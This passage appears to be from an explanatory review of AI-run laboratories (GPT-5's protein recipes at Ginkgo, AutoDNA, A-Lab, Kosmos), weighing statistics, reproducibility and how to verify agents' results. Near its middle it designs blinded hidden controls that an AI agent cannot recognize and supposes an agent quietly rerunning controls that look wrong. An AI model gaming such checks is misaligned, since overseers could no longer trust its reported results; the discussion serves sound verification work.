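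Even when the variation between copies is only 17 per cent, a recipe can easily come first by luck. The average of four copies has a standard error of 17 ÷ √4, or 8.5 per cent. If all 7,809 recipes in Step 5 had been equally good, the best-looking one would still have seemed about a third better than average. The remedy is to retest the leading recipes in fresh wells or tubes, which Smith and colleagues did.

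### Testing the $422 figure

The $422 figure comes from the repeat tests in 2-millilitre tubes. Smith and colleagues state that people ran the tube tests of Step 3 recipes by hand. They do not say this about Steps 4 and 5, but they describe only one tube procedure, so people probably ran those tests by hand too. GPT-5 designed the winning recipe, but the $422 figure most likely depended on manual pipetting.

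The container matters a great deal, because the reaction needs oxygen and a tube exposes more of the liquid to air. The winning recipe made 3.04 grams per litre in tubes but only 0.29 in the robots' 384-well plates, which works out to about $4,400 per gram at the same ingredient cost. Smith's team estimated from a graph that Olsen and colleagues' recipe made roughly 0.25 grams per litre in such plates, which would be about $6,700 per gram. Another of GPT-5's recipes, which cost $430 per gram in tubes, made 0.72 grams per litre in the plates and would cost about $1,800 per gram there. GPT-5 may therefore have improved production in the robots' plates by much more than 40 per cent. But the eight readings behind the 0.72 had a standard deviation of 0.38, and the plate figure for Olsen and colleagues' recipe is only an estimate.

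The comparison in tubes is fair in one respect, because Olsen's group measured its own recipe in the same type of tube. But Smith and colleagues took the older recipe's yield from the published paper and report no side-by-side run in their own lab, so the two measurements differ in more than the recipe. Ginkgo grew its bacteria by a different method and measured yield against protein standards it had made itself. If Ginkgo overestimated the concentration of its standards by 10 per cent, the real cost would be about $464 instead of $422.

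Olsen and colleagues had sent their recipe to two other universities, where different researchers prepared their own reagents and lysate, and the yields at the three sites agreed within about 9 per cent. The 27 per cent increase that Smith's team reports is well above that, which counts in favour of the result. But three sites are too few to show how much yields vary between laboratories in general, and Ginkgo was not among them.

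A breakdown of the published costs raises a larger problem. The table assumes that Smith and colleagues' reagent cost of $26 per gram is for the $422 recipe.

| | Olsen and colleagues' recipe | The $422 recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Lysate, share of volume | 30% | 25% |
| DNA, nanomoles per litre | 8.7 | 5 |
| Reagents, per litre | $143 | $79 |
| Lysate and DNA, per litre | $1,533 | $1,204 |
| Total, per litre | $1,676 | $1,283 |
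| Protein, grams per litre | 2.4 | 3.04 |
| Cost per gram | $698 | $422 |

The new recipe saves $393 per litre, of which $329 comes from using less lysate and DNA. But the platform set the amounts of both, and the robots put the same amounts into every standard well, so the $329 saving did not come from GPT-5's choice of reagents.

If Ginkgo had mixed the older reagents with these smaller amounts of lysate and DNA, the ingredients would have cost $1,347 per litre. If Ginkgo's lysate had still produced 3.04 grams per litre, the cost would have been $443 per gram, and GPT-5's recipe would have improved on it by only 5 per cent. If the yield had dropped to 1.5 grams per litre with less lysate, the cost would have been $898 per gram, and GPT-5's recipe would have cut it by more than half. Either outcome is possible, since Olsen and colleagues found their recipe quite sensitive to the amount of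 lysate. Ginkgo could have measured the actual yield with a few extra tubes.

The six best recipes also differ little in cost, from $422 to $470 per gram, and their yields typically varied by 6 to 10 per cent between copies of the same recipe. The article does not give the number of recipes that staff tried in tubes. If they tried 20 equally good recipes, with four copies of each and a variation of 10 per cent, the best would look about 9 per cent better than average by luck. This is a good reason to treat the six as a group and not to put much weight on the exact figure of $422.

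The saving may not extend to other proteins. Smith's team used one of the six recipes, the $466 one, to make twelve other proteins. Six of the twelve were plentiful enough to see on a gel, a standard way of separating proteins by size, and a more sensitive test detected nine. In *Ginkgo co-founder Reshma Shetty on autonomous labs* (Buntz, 2026), Shetty cited a saying among biologists, "you get what you screen for", and said she expects GPT-5 would find a different recipe if asked to optimize for a range of proteins. Olsen and colleagues measured the soluble yield of 23 proteins made with their own recipe, and all 23 cost less in reagents per gram than with an older standard recipe.

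### Dividing the credit

The largest improvement came in Step 3, when both companies changed several things at once. GPT-5 gained access to a computer, the internet, data analysis software, and much more information about each plate. It also received Olsen and colleagues' August 2025 preprint, which described the recipe it was supposed to beat. Ginkgo's staff had also switched to a new DNA design and improved the way they made lysate. Smith and colleagues credit the combination of changes and do not try to separate their effects.

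The team could have separated the largest parts of the improvement with little extra work. Staff could have rerun the 78 best recipes from Step 2 with the new DNA and lysate, and any rise in yield would have been due to the materials. This would have needed only one of the 480 plates. The team could also have tested how much the preprint helped by having two copies of GPT-5 design plates with the same tools and giving only one copy the preprint. They would have had to keep the other copy from finding it online.

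In earlier rounds, without the preprint, GPT-5 noted that nucleoside triphosphates, an expensive form of nucleotide, were the main reagent cost, and it proposed trying cheaper monophosphates. Olsen and colleagues had made the same change. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) counts this proposal among the strongest signs that GPT-5 was doing more than searching through combinations. It suggests that GPT-5 had useful knowledge of biochemistry, but three of the nine older recipes that Olsen's group tested for comparison already used monophosphates, so GPT-5 could have learned the idea from the literature during training. As with the hypothetical language model that proposes a yeast gene, a record of the conversation can't show whether GPT-5 recalled the idea or reasoned its way to it.

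Jewett praised the result, but his comments don't entirely fit a dramatic advance. "Honestly, it's a pretty big deal," he said in Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*. According to Buntz, he also told Nature that the new recipe is "broadly similar" to his own, and that it is hard to know how much his group's published work had helped GPT-5. Most components of the $422 recipe do appear in the older recipe, although the new one has less of each monophosphate, with guanine in place of one of them, and more ribose.

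Ginkgo has described the human role in different ways. Ginkgo Bioworks (2026) announced a system that worked "with minimal human involvement". Shetty told Buntz that people chose the problem, the objective and the limits, GPT-5 worked out the details of the experiments, and the laboratory carried them out. According to the article's list of contributions, eight people made lysate, five prepared stock solutions, eight loaded and unloaded the machines or did manual experiments, and six monitored the laboratory remotely. OpenAI acknowledges in its announcement, *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), that improving protocols and handling reagents needed human oversight. "Minimal" is a reasonable description of the human role in designing each plate, but it is misleading for the whole project.

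### Two flawed plates out of 480

Smith and colleagues report that the model rarely produced false or invented output (hallucination), because fewer than 1 per cent of the plates that ran had a flawed design. The two flawed plates show fairly precisely which errors a schema can and can't detect.

On one plate, GPT-5 tried to override the fixed 2 µL of standard buffer to make room for more reagents, and the wells ended up with more than 20 µL. Joy Jiao, who leads life sciences research at OpenAI, seems to have been describing the same plate when she told Scientific American that GPT-5 had set the volume of water to a negative number. Such an error could pass a check on the total volume. For example, if the reagents came to 11,600 nanolitres and the water to −600, the total would be the required 11,000, but a robot can't dispense a negative volume, so the well would receive 600 nanolitres too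 much. A rule against negative volumes would stop this, and the team updated the schema to prevent the error from recurring.

The two accounts differ on when anyone noticed the flaws. Smith and colleagues write that they discovered both after running the experiments. Scientific American reports that Ginkgo's technicians saw the problem and ran the experiments anyway, at a slightly larger volume. If this was the same plate, then a person caught a problem that the schema had allowed, and the decision to continue should appear in the record as a deviation from the plan.

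The other flaw was a unit error in GPT-5's code, which converted nanolitres to microlitres by dividing by a million instead of a thousand, so a planned 1.2 µL became 0.0012 µL. The final plate is described as having only glucose and ribose in its wells. That must refer only to the reagents GPT-5 controlled, since the robots normally added lysate, DNA and standard buffer to every plate. Without nucleotides, the mixture could not make RNA, and it produced no protein.

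The schema could accept this plate because glucose and ribose were both permitted reagents, and none of the rules that Smith and colleagues describe required a well to contain everything protein synthesis needs. They say the schema verified designs as "scientifically valid", but it only tested whether the laboratory could run them.

Unlike with the blocked tip, the robots apparently followed the file correctly, so better sensors would not have helped. The mistake was that the file did not match the plan in GPT-5's notebook entry. Software could catch this by using the stock concentrations already stored in the schema to calculate what each well would contain, then comparing the result with the plan.

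Another option is to require a source of nucleotides in every well. The rule would have to be loose, because some of GPT-5's more useful recipes partly replaced the usual nucleotides with cheaper related compounds. Flagging unusual plates for a person to review would be safer than rejecting them automatically, as long as it didn't flag too many.

The figure of "less than 1 per cent" doesn't count designs that failed validation, and the article does not say how many there were. If GPT-5 had drafted 960 plates and 200 had failed, to use invented numbers, about one draft in five would have been faulty. The figure therefore measures GPT-5 and the schema together, not how often GPT-5 makes mistakes. That is a fair way to judge the whole system, since the schema is meant to remove bad drafts.

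It also leaves out flaws that nobody noticed. A plate with no protein is hard to miss, but if the unit error had affected only one salt, the wells might have made somewhat less protein, and GPT-5 could have concluded that the recipes were poor. Even for flaws that people noticed, two in 480 is consistent with a true rate of about 0.05 to 1.5 per cent.

### What the notebooks and the graders add

GPT-5's notebook entries described how it had analysed earlier results, which results were unexpected and what to try next. Entries that reported problems with variation led staff to improve the stock solutions. GPT-5 also proposed more than 20 new reagents, several of which ended up in the best recipes. A later section discusses whether the entries give the real reasons for GPT-5's choices.

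The biological explanations need more caution. At the end, GPT-5 summarized what it had learned from Steps 3 to 5, with guidance from people, who also recalculated the median yields. It concluded, among other things, that spermidine, a cheap molecule found in cells, increases yield. In Step 5, recipes with spermidine had a median of 0.253 grams per litre, against 0.131 without it, and both confidence intervals were narrow. But GPT-5 chose which recipes received spermidine. If it tended to add spermidine to recipes that were already promising, the medians would differ even if spermidine did nothing. The narrow intervals don't rule this out, because they only reflect the large number of wells. The $422 recipe contains no spermidine, so spermidine is not essential. To test whether it helps, the laboratory would need to run the same recipes with and without it. Smith and colleagues call GPT-5's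 observations plausible and say that they need further experiments.

In Steps 0 to 2, another language model, acting as a senior scientist, criticized and scored each design and its justification. Smith and colleagues could not conclude that a higher score meant a better design, because the best recipes came from designs with both high and low scores, and costs kept falling in Steps 3 and 4, when the team used no scores.

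This is only weak evidence that such scores are useless. The team used them to select designs, so it may never have run many of the lowest-scoring ones, which would make a real relationship between scores and yields harder to see. Steps 3 and 4 also had better materials and tools, which could have outweighed the loss of a helpful score. A fair test would run a random selection of designs and compare their scores with their yields. Until someone does that, a grader's approval of the reasoning behind a design gives little reason to expect that the recipe will work.

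### How many reactions were there?

The published totals do not agree. Smith and colleagues report 480 plates with 29,527 different recipes in one passage, but later give more than 580 plates, 36,000 recipes and almost 150,000 data points. The plates listed for the six steps add up to 480, but the recipes add up to 28,008, which is 1,519 fewer than 29,527. Overlap between steps can't explain the gap, because counting a repeated recipe only once would make the total smaller than the sum.

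Counting places on the plates partly reconciles some of the other figures. With 78 recipes on each, 480 plates have room for 37,440 recipes, including repeats. The figure of 36,000 might include every run of each recipe, minus a few failures, while 29,527 might be the number of distinct recipes. If each recipe filled four wells, 37,440 recipes would fill 149,760 wells, which fits "almost 150,000". On this reading, OpenAI was wrong to describe the 36,000 as "unique" recipes, and also wrong to call them "reactions" elsewhere in the same announcement, since each recipe would account for four reactions.

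The 100 extra plates remain unexplained. Smith and colleagues call the 580 "microtiter plates", a term that could include the 96-well plates they used for repeat tests, and perhaps trial runs. Ginkgo said in its press release that all 580 had 384 wells. The discrepancy affects any error rate or success rate that uses these totals, but not the cost of the winning recipe, which depends on a few tubes. A public list of every plate, with its date and purpose, would resolve the discrepancy.

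### What outsiders can check

Smith and colleagues have published the six best recipes, the DNA sequence, the reagent prices, the scoring instructions and one example of a notebook entry. Readers can also download the schema and test whether a given plate file would pass. The article names no public archive for the plate files, the raw brightness readings or the rest of the notebook entries. Without them, outsiders can't recalculate the yields, look for unnoticed flaws or spot-check random plates, a method that a later section describes.

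The more important check on the cost claim is to test the recipes, which anyone with a suitable laboratory can do. Ginkgo sells the improved reaction mix, and Scientific American reports that experiments on Ginkgo's cloud laboratory start at $39. A test there with Ginkgo's own lysate would mainly show repeatability. To show reproducibility, other laboratories would have to make their own lysate and run both recipes side by side, much as Olsen and colleagues did at three universities.

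No one appears to have published such an independent repeat. Olsen and colleagues published their peer-reviewed paper in Nature Communications in March 2026. In June, Yellowstone Public Radio's *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* reported that the GPT-5 paper had not been peer reviewed. The companies also have a commercial interest in the result. Buntz notes that Ginkgo sells the automation used in the study and that its share price jumped on the announcement.

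Ginkgo's chief executive, Jason Kelly, has since spent months planning a contest in which a leading scientist and OpenAI's latest models would compete to design a variety of proteins, according to The Information's *Inside the Drama Behind a Biology Contest*. If both sides had to use the same DNA, lysate and containers, and someone independent measured the yields, the contest could provide the direct comparison that the February study lacked.

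## AutoDNA: experiments whose outcome tests the process

Some experiments have a correct answer that is known in advance. For example, if a laboratory writes a sentence into DNA and later reads the same sentence back, the match is evidence that its machines, chemistry and software worked together. Smith and colleagues had no such answer when GPT-5 searched for a cheaper way to make protein at Ginkgo, because nobody knew what the best possible recipe would cost. AutoDNA, an autonomous laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, has run several experiments whose results can be checked against a known answer.

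The preprint *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) described an early version of AutoDNA. Nature published the team's later paper on 4 November 2026, according to *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世* (江, 2026) in the newspaper China Science Daily.

### From a typed request to moving machines

In the preprint, six AI agents divide the work. A planner drafts procedures with help from an agent that searches the literature, and drops any that need reagents a stock-keeping agent can't supply. A programming agent turns the procedure into code. An execution agent runs the code and reports the results. If the results fall short, a sixth agent suggests why and the planner tries again.

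The instruments accept different commands, so the programming agent first reads their manuals and represents each machine as a few functions, which Wu and colleagues call atomic services. For a thermal cycler, which heats and cools small tubes, one service sets the temperature and another starts the reaction. Each service has a plain-language description. Without these services, the agent wrote only a general outline that no machine could run.

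Before a real run, AutoDNA tests the code in a simulation that tracks liquid volumes and checks container positions and instrument settings, according to *刚刚，上海交大AI原生实验室AutoDNA登上Nature* (2026), a report on the Chinese web portal Sina (新浪网). In a commentary for Nature, the Stanford data scientist James Zou says the simulation once caught code that would have measured fluorescence before the sample container was in the instrument. In the preprint, the programming agent found that its own code was missing a transfer step, so the machines would have heated and measured empty wells.

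These were errors in the code, which a simulation can find by tracing what each command does. But the simulation assumes that each command works, so it would miss a blocked pipette tip.

The execution agent also tracks which machines are busy. When three users' experiments competed for equipment, the agents rewrote one user's code to replace an occupied heater with a thermal cycler. Running similar synthesis procedures together cut the total time from 1,435 minutes to 399. An auditor would therefore need the final code and a log of which machine ran each step, since the experiment may not have used the machine in the original plan.

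### What people still did

Freedom Bunker's *China’s New ‘AutoDNA’ AI Lab Needs Humans For Just Two Chores* (2026) describes the human role as only restocking and maintenance. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) gives a longer list from the Nature paper. People built and configured the laboratory, prepared reagents, helped after a few equipment failures and interpreted some of the results.

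The last two tasks matter most here. If someone freed a jammed plate or decided what a faint signal meant, a good result is evidence about the laboratory and that person together, so the record should show when and how often people stepped in. It should also give the number of operations, because a few failures would be impressive in thousands of operations but not in one short virus test.

Outside experts reacted differently to AutoDNA's autonomy. Freedom Bunker quotes the chemical engineer Milad Abolhasani, who called it remarkable. Julius Lucks, a synthetic biologist, worried that once an operation like this is running, "You can't keep track of it". Haibo Chen, one of AutoDNA's developers, replied that the laboratory would need human authorization at certain points and a way to monitor and pause experiments. Turner relays both comments from Nature's news report. Lucks's objection is strongest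 for experiments with an unknown answer, because when somebody knows the right answer, checking the outcome can partly make up for the lack of an observer.

### A sentence goes into DNA and comes back

DNA contains four bases, A, C, G and T, so each base can carry two bits of data. The message was "Intelligence is the ability to adapt to change.", according to *Yapay zekanın yönettiği laboratuvar ilk deneyinde kanser izini buldu*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü. In standard computer text, the capital I is 01001001. Under the simplest code (A = 00, C = 01, G = 10, T = 11), it becomes CAGC, and the whole 47-character sentence takes 188 bases. Wu and colleagues do not describe the code they used. A practical code would need extra bases, for example to mark each strand's place in the message.

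AutoDNA then made 78 strands of DNA. In each cycle, an enzyme adds one base carrying a chemical block that stops a second base from joining, and another reagent removes the block before the next cycle. The laboratory stored the strands, sequenced them and decoded the bases, and the output matched the original data exactly.

新浪网 reports a run of 203.5 hours and 11,382 hardware operations, with people clearing waste and restocking supplies when the system prompted them. The preprint reports 9,365 operations in 162.9 hours, also with 78 strands and exact recovery. The later duration is about 25% longer and the operation count about 22% higher, so the later figures probably come from another run rather than a new way of counting. The preprint counts each call to an atomic service as one operation, so its total measures logged commands and doesn't show that anyone confirmed the physical events.

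### How much the match proves

If the message had been 47 random eight-bit characters, the chance of guessing it would have been 1 in 2³⁷⁶, or about 1 in 10¹¹³. A match would have been excellent evidence that information had passed through the whole chain. Comparing the decoded text with the original would also have tested for faults that nobody had anticipated. A camera or pressure sensor detects only certain kinds of failure, but this comparison would have revealed any fault that garbled the text, whether it was a wrong reagent, a misread manual or a bug in the decoder.

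AutoDNA's message was a familiar quotation, which makes the test somewhat weaker. In the preprint, the planning agent, a language model, both encodes and decodes the message with its "existing knowledge". The quotation's familiarity doesn't matter if the agent wrote a fixed decoding program and ran it. But if the agent interpreted the sequences itself, it could have filled gaps in a damaged message by recognizing the quotation or reusing the text it had encoded. Nothing suggests this happened, and Wu and colleagues report that all 78 strands were read accurately. Still, using a random message and a decoder that had never received it would remove the doubt with almost no extra work.

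Outsiders may be able to check the decoding by running the raw sequences through separate software, without the language model. Freedom Bunker reports that the code is on GitHub and that the sequencing data and agent outputs are on Zenodo, a public archive.

Even that would not rule out deceit, because an operator who has the original sentence could copy it into the results or simulate the sequencing data. The best protection is the DNA itself, since another laboratory could sequence a leftover sample. *DNA信息存储的可靠性研究进展* (岳, 郑 and colleagues, 2025), a review of reliability in DNA storage, gives a theoretical half-life of tens of thousands of years or more for well-packaged DNA. An inspector would therefore have far longer to request a sample than with a plate of living cells.

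### Faults that redundancy can hide

An exact match does not mean that every operation went well. In the preprint's synthesis experiments, an average of 97.7 per cent of strands gained the intended base in each cycle. At that rate, 0.977⁸, or 83 per cent, of eight-base strands would have no missing base. If the sequencer had read only one molecule for each of 78 eight-base sequences, the chance that all 78 molecules were complete would be about one in two million.

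Recovery is possible because each strand exists in many copies. Software can line up the readings and take the most common base at each position. If each reading independently has a 3 per cent chance of being wrong at a given position, the majority of five readings is wrong at about one position in 4,000.

Many DNA storage systems also use error-correcting codes, which add spare information that the decoder can use to rebuild what is missing. For example, three strands might hold the numbers 2, 3 and 1, and a fourth their sum, 6. If the second strand is lost, the decoder subtracts 2 and 1 from 6 to get 3. 岳 and colleagues describe several much more efficient codes and note that many experiments have recovered their data without error.

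Whether a blocked tip would show up therefore depends on how it failed. A partly blocked tip that delivered too little enzyme might lower the yield in every cycle without changing the message. A tip that delivered nothing during one cycle would leave the same base out of every copy of a strand. Comparing copies could not restore that base, although an error-correcting code might.

Researchers can make such faults visible by publishing the error rates before correction. Wu and colleagues did so for their synthesis experiments, reporting rates of 2.35 per cent for missing bases, 0.25 per cent for extra bases and 0.12 per cent for wrong bases. They suspect that the magnetic beads holding the DNA were clumping. Missing bases were also the main error in the storage run, where the team recovered the message intact without having solved the physical problem.

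### A known mutation, a virus and a published yield

The cancer test also had a known answer. AutoDNA analysed DNA from a clinical sample and found KRAS G13D, a change of one amino acid in a protein that helps control cell growth. According to Sözcü, clinical testing had already identified the mutation. AutoDNA's result is a useful confirmation because the first result came from outside AutoDNA.

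The correct KRAS result is much weaker evidence than the recovered sentence. Only a handful of KRAS mutations are common in cancer, so a system that guessed among them would sometimes be right, and one that always reported G13D would have passed. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, one correct result is also compatible with a method that detects the mutation in only 5 per cent of the samples that contain it. To show that the method detects at least 95 per cent, the laboratory would need to test 59 positive samples with no misses. It would also need samples without the mutation to measure false alarms.

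The researchers compared AutoDNA with people on a test for African swine fever virus. 新浪网 reports that the laboratory used a commercial kit and people followed the same procedure by hand. According to the preprint, the two sets of fluorescence readings were statistically equivalent for identical samples, and both methods agreed on which samples were positive. A flaw in the kit would affect both methods, but the comparison isolates what the agents and robots contributed.

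The claim that AutoDNA matched experts at making DNA is based on a looser comparison. Wu and colleagues compared its yield with a published result from manual work, which they did not repeat alongside their own experiments. The agents tried different buffers, added a detergent, raised the concentrations of the enzyme and other reagents, and stopped when shorter reactions began to reduce the yield. The final yield per cycle was 97.7 per cent in the preprint and 97.8 per cent in the Nature paper, according to 新浪网.

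Small differences in this figure matter for long strands. About 10 per cent of 100-base strands would be complete at 97.7 per cent, compared with 27 per cent at 98.7 per cent. The preprint's test strand had only eight bases, all of them G or T. The result supports the claim that AutoDNA did about as well as the published method on a short strand. Experts using AutoDNA's reagents and instruments might have done better or worse.

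### Known answers that the AI cannot recognize

The hidden controls that let a cloud laboratory's customer check its operator can also check an AI agent. Ordinary plate controls do part of the job, but the software usually knows where they are. An agent could repeat a control that looked wrong and accept a patient's sample that was just as bad. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026), a preprint on agent-run biology, lists silent failures, drift over time, contamination and sample mix-ups among the persistent problems. Different hidden samples can reveal different faults:

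| Hidden sample in a KRAS test | Fault it could reveal |
|---|---|
| DNA with a known mutation | A missed mutation or a failed transfer |
| DNA known to have no mutation | A false alarm |
| Water | Contamination from other samples |
| One patient's DNA in two tubes with different numbers | A mix-up or an unstable result |
| The same known DNA in runs weeks apart | Drift |

The procedure needs some care, because an AI agent may have more ways than a human technician to find out which samples are tests:

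1. Someone outside the project prepares the hidden samples in the same tubes, volumes and liquid as the real ones.
2. That person numbers all the tubes at random, publishes a checksum of the key and keeps the key itself on a computer that the agents can't reach.
3. The agents receive one request covering every tube, with no hint that some are tests.
4. The laboratory submits all its results, including any repeats, before anyone opens the key.

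If the laboratory gets all 20 hidden samples right, its true error rate on such samples could still be as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. About 300 correct results would lower that limit to 1 per cent. A laboratory could reach 300 by including two hidden samples in each of 150 runs, but the total would mean little if the laboratory changed the language model or an important instrument halfway through.

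A pass justifies more confidence in the real results from the same runs, provided that the real samples resemble the hidden ones. Success with plentiful, clean DNA is weak evidence that the process would work on a damaged sample in which one molecule in a thousand carries the mutation. A correct reading of KRAS also does not show that an agent's advice about treatment is sound. Finding the cause of a failure still requires execution evidence.

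Open-ended experiments are harder to check this way, because a wrong measurement can look like an ordinary result. When AutoDNA's synthesis yield was low, for example, one agent proposed that the enzyme was working inefficiently, but clumped beads could also have lowered the yield. If every round had included a hidden recipe with a known yield, a drop in its yield too would have pointed to a handling problem rather than a poor choice of reagents.

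That would test the measurements but not the agents' skill at choosing experiments. To test their choices, an outside group could set a problem it had solved but not published, such as finding good conditions for an unfamiliar enzyme, so the agents could not look up or recall the solution. If they reached a similar yield, they would have shown that they could solve that problem, though they might still fail at others. The outside group's solution might not be the best one, so if the agents reported a higher yield, another laboratory would need to test their solution.

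## Three AI-made findings that outsiders checked

AutoDNA's developers could check a decoded sentence against the original. Most research has no known answer, so outsiders have to check it using whatever the researchers release. Chemists used X-ray measurements released by A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, to check its claim of 41 new compounds. Other scientists graded reports by an AI agent called Kosmos, one statement at a time. Since September 2026, Anthropic and a biologist in Copenhagen have been in dispute over whether the language model Claude found a family of viral enzymes independently of his unpublished work.

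### A-Lab and its diffraction patterns

A-Lab makes inorganic powders, not biological samples, but the dispute over its results is one of the best documented for any autonomous laboratory. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, Nature, November 2023) describes the system. The team gave it 58 target compounds that computer calculations had predicted to be stable. Software proposed recipes modelled on published ones, robots mixed and heated the powders, and an X-ray instrument measured the product. If the target made up less than half of the product, the software could try another recipe. After 17 days, the team reported success with 41 of the 58 targets.

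That count depends on identifying each powder correctly. The atoms in a crystal form regularly spaced layers, which reflect X-rays strongly only at certain angles:

λ = 2d sin θ

Here λ is the wavelength of the X-rays, d is the distance between layers and θ is the angle between the beam and the layers. The instrument's scale shows 2θ. With the usual copper X-ray source, layers 2.11 ångströms apart (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre) give a peak at 42.9 degrees on that scale. Each compound has its own set of peaks, and a mixture's pattern contains the peaks of all its compounds, overlaid.

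A-Lab's software first used a machine-learning model to suggest which compounds were present. Nobody had measured patterns for compounds that nobody had made, so the team calculated them from the predicted crystal structures. The software then carried out Rietveld refinement, a standard method that calculates the pattern of a proposed mixture and adjusts it to match the measurements. The adjustments cover the amount of each compound, the distances between atoms, the widths of the peaks and the background. A common measure of the remaining mismatch is:

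Rwp = √[Σ w(y_obs − y_calc)² ÷ Σ w(y_obs)²]

The measured and calculated intensities at each angle are y_obs and y_calc, and the weight w, usually 1 ÷ y_obs, allows for noise. The fit can be bad even when Rwp is low. If the calculation misses half of a peak 100 counts high, Rwp at that point alone is 50 per cent. If the same peak sits on a background of 900 counts that the software matches perfectly, Rwp falls to 5 per cent, although the calculation still misses 50 counts. Chemists therefore look at the graph as well as the score.

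Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, did so within days of publication and began to question the fits on social media. He, Leslie Schoop of Princeton and their colleagues then went through every reported product, which they counted as 43. Their article, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), concludes that the work had discovered no new materials. Some fits were too poor to identify anything, and some compounds were already known. It also concludes that automated Rietveld analysis was not yet reliable.

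Their most interesting objection is that the predictions gave each element its own fixed positions in the crystal. In real crystals, metals of similar size often share positions at random, as magnesium and nickel do in simple oxides. The ordered and disordered versions can have the same chemical formula and nearly the same strong peaks. Order usually adds a few weak peaks, because the pattern of atoms repeats over a longer distance. For example, if ordering created layers 4.86 ångströms apart, a peak should appear at 18.2 degrees. Without such peaks, there is no evidence for the predicted compound, and the powder may well be a disordered material that chemists have known for decades.

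Missing peaks are stronger evidence for some metals than for others. X-rays scatter from electrons, and the strength of an ordering peak depends roughly on the square of the difference in electron number between the two metals. That square is 256 for magnesium and nickel but only 1 for manganese and iron, so an ordered arrangement of manganese and iron could be almost undetectable with this instrument. The data then can't show whether A-Lab made its target, and a claim to a new compound needs positive evidence.

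Gerbrand Ceder, who led the Berkeley team, acknowledged in a public reply that a person could produce better refinements. He defended the work as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory could do. This reasonably answers complaints about untidy fits, but it does less to answer the objection about disorder, since a careful fit to the wrong arrangement of atoms is still wrong. The disagreement was also partly about the word "novel". Making a compound that chemists have made before isn't a discovery, but it is a fair test of the software if the compound was missing from its training data, much as known genes served as positive controls for Adam.

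To check the identification of the powders, the critics needed the diffraction patterns, which the Berkeley team had published. Their objections could hold even if the robots had made no mistakes, so a perfect command log and a camera on every furnace would have left the identification just as doubtful.

### Kosmos and the linked statement

Kosmos analyses data that a user supplies, reads scientific papers and writes a report. It runs no physical experiments. FutureHouse, a non-profit research organisation in San Francisco, and its commercial spin-off Edison Scientific released it in November 2025. According to *Kosmos* (2025), by Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, a run lasts up to 12 hours, and on average Kosmos reads 1,500 papers and runs 42,000 lines of code in that time. Few users could check that much material, so the developers made Kosmos link each statement in its report to either the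 code that produced the result or a paper.

This improves on a list of references at the end. If a report lists a gene as twice as active in old neurons, a reader can open the analysis, find the calculation and rerun it.

The developers asked independent scientists to judge 102 statements from three reports. The published accuracy was 85.5 per cent for statements about data analysis, 82.1 per cent for statements about the literature and 57.9 per cent for synthesis statements, which combine findings into an interpretation. The counts below reproduce those percentages, but the example statements are invented.

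| Type of statement | Example | Accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | "Gene A is less active in old neurons" | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature | "Earlier studies link gene A to membrane repair" | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Synthesis | "Loss of gene A makes old neurons vulnerable" | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

The overall figure of 79.4 per cent is calculated correctly, but the sample is too small to justify the decimal place. With 102 statements, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 71 to 86 per cent. For the 19 synthesis statements, it runs from 36 to 77 per cent. Even these ranges are probably too narrow, because statements in the same report share data and can share mistakes. Still, chance is unlikely to explain the lower accuracy of synthesis statements. If all three types were equally accurate, a gap this large would occur only about 2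 per cent of the time.

The overall figure also depends on the mix of statement types. A report in which half of the statements were synthesis would score about 71 per cent at the same rates. And the average gives a minor detail as much weight as the main conclusion, which is usually a synthesis statement. Someone deciding whether to spend a year following up a Kosmos report should probably use the 58 per cent rate for synthesis statements instead.

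Synthesis is harder partly because no single source contains the answer. Scientists can check a calculation by repeating it and a citation by reading the paper, but to check an interpretation they have to consider what else could explain the same findings. Edison Scientific has acknowledged that Kosmos often pursues results that are statistically significant but scientifically irrelevant. Such results are likely when a system runs so many analyses. As in Eve's tests of published claims, some comparisons will pass the usual threshold by chance, and each of them can have a working link to correct code.

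One finding that Mitchener and colleagues highlight is that high blood levels of an enzyme called SOD2 may reduce scarring of the heart muscle. Kosmos based this on human genetic data, using Mendelian randomization, a method that treats inherited DNA variants that raise the enzyme's level as a natural experiment. A reader can follow Kosmos's links, confirm that the data are real and get the same numbers from the code. But the conclusion also depends on the assumption that the variants affect the heart only through SOD2, which someone who knows the genetics has to judge. If one of the variants also alters a neighbouring gene that affects the heart, the conclusion could be false even though every link works and every calculation is right.

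An outside evaluation, *When AI Does Science* (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2025), soon tested Kosmos's hypotheses instead of its individual statements. It examined three problems in radiation biology and compared the genes Kosmos had picked with genes chosen at random. This is a demanding test because the activity of many genes rises and falls together, so almost any set may seem to predict something.

- Kosmos proposed that cells with more active DNA-repair genes would respond more strongly to radiation through p53, the tumour-suppressing gene. The correlation was weak, ran in the opposite direction and was no better than for random genes.
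- It also proposed two genes as predictors of the radiation response in breast cancer cells. One had only a weak association. The other, CDO1, had a correlation of 0.70, which about 0.4 per cent of random genes could match.
- A set of twelve genes predicted the return of prostate cancer with a score of 0.61, where 0.5 is guessing. That was statistically significant, but other sets of genes could achieve an effect of similar size.

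Nusrat and Nusrat counted one well-supported discovery, one uncertain result and one false hypothesis. Three problems are too few to estimate a success rate. The comparison with random genes is more useful than these counts because any user can easily repeat it on a new Kosmos report.

Mitchener and colleagues also report that three of the seven findings they highlight matched human results in preprints or unpublished manuscripts that Kosmos had not opened during its run. The models inside Kosmos could still have learned the answers in training. The same doubt applies to GPT-5's recipes at Ginkgo and is central to the argument over Claude.

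### Claude's enzymes and a biologist's unpublished drafts

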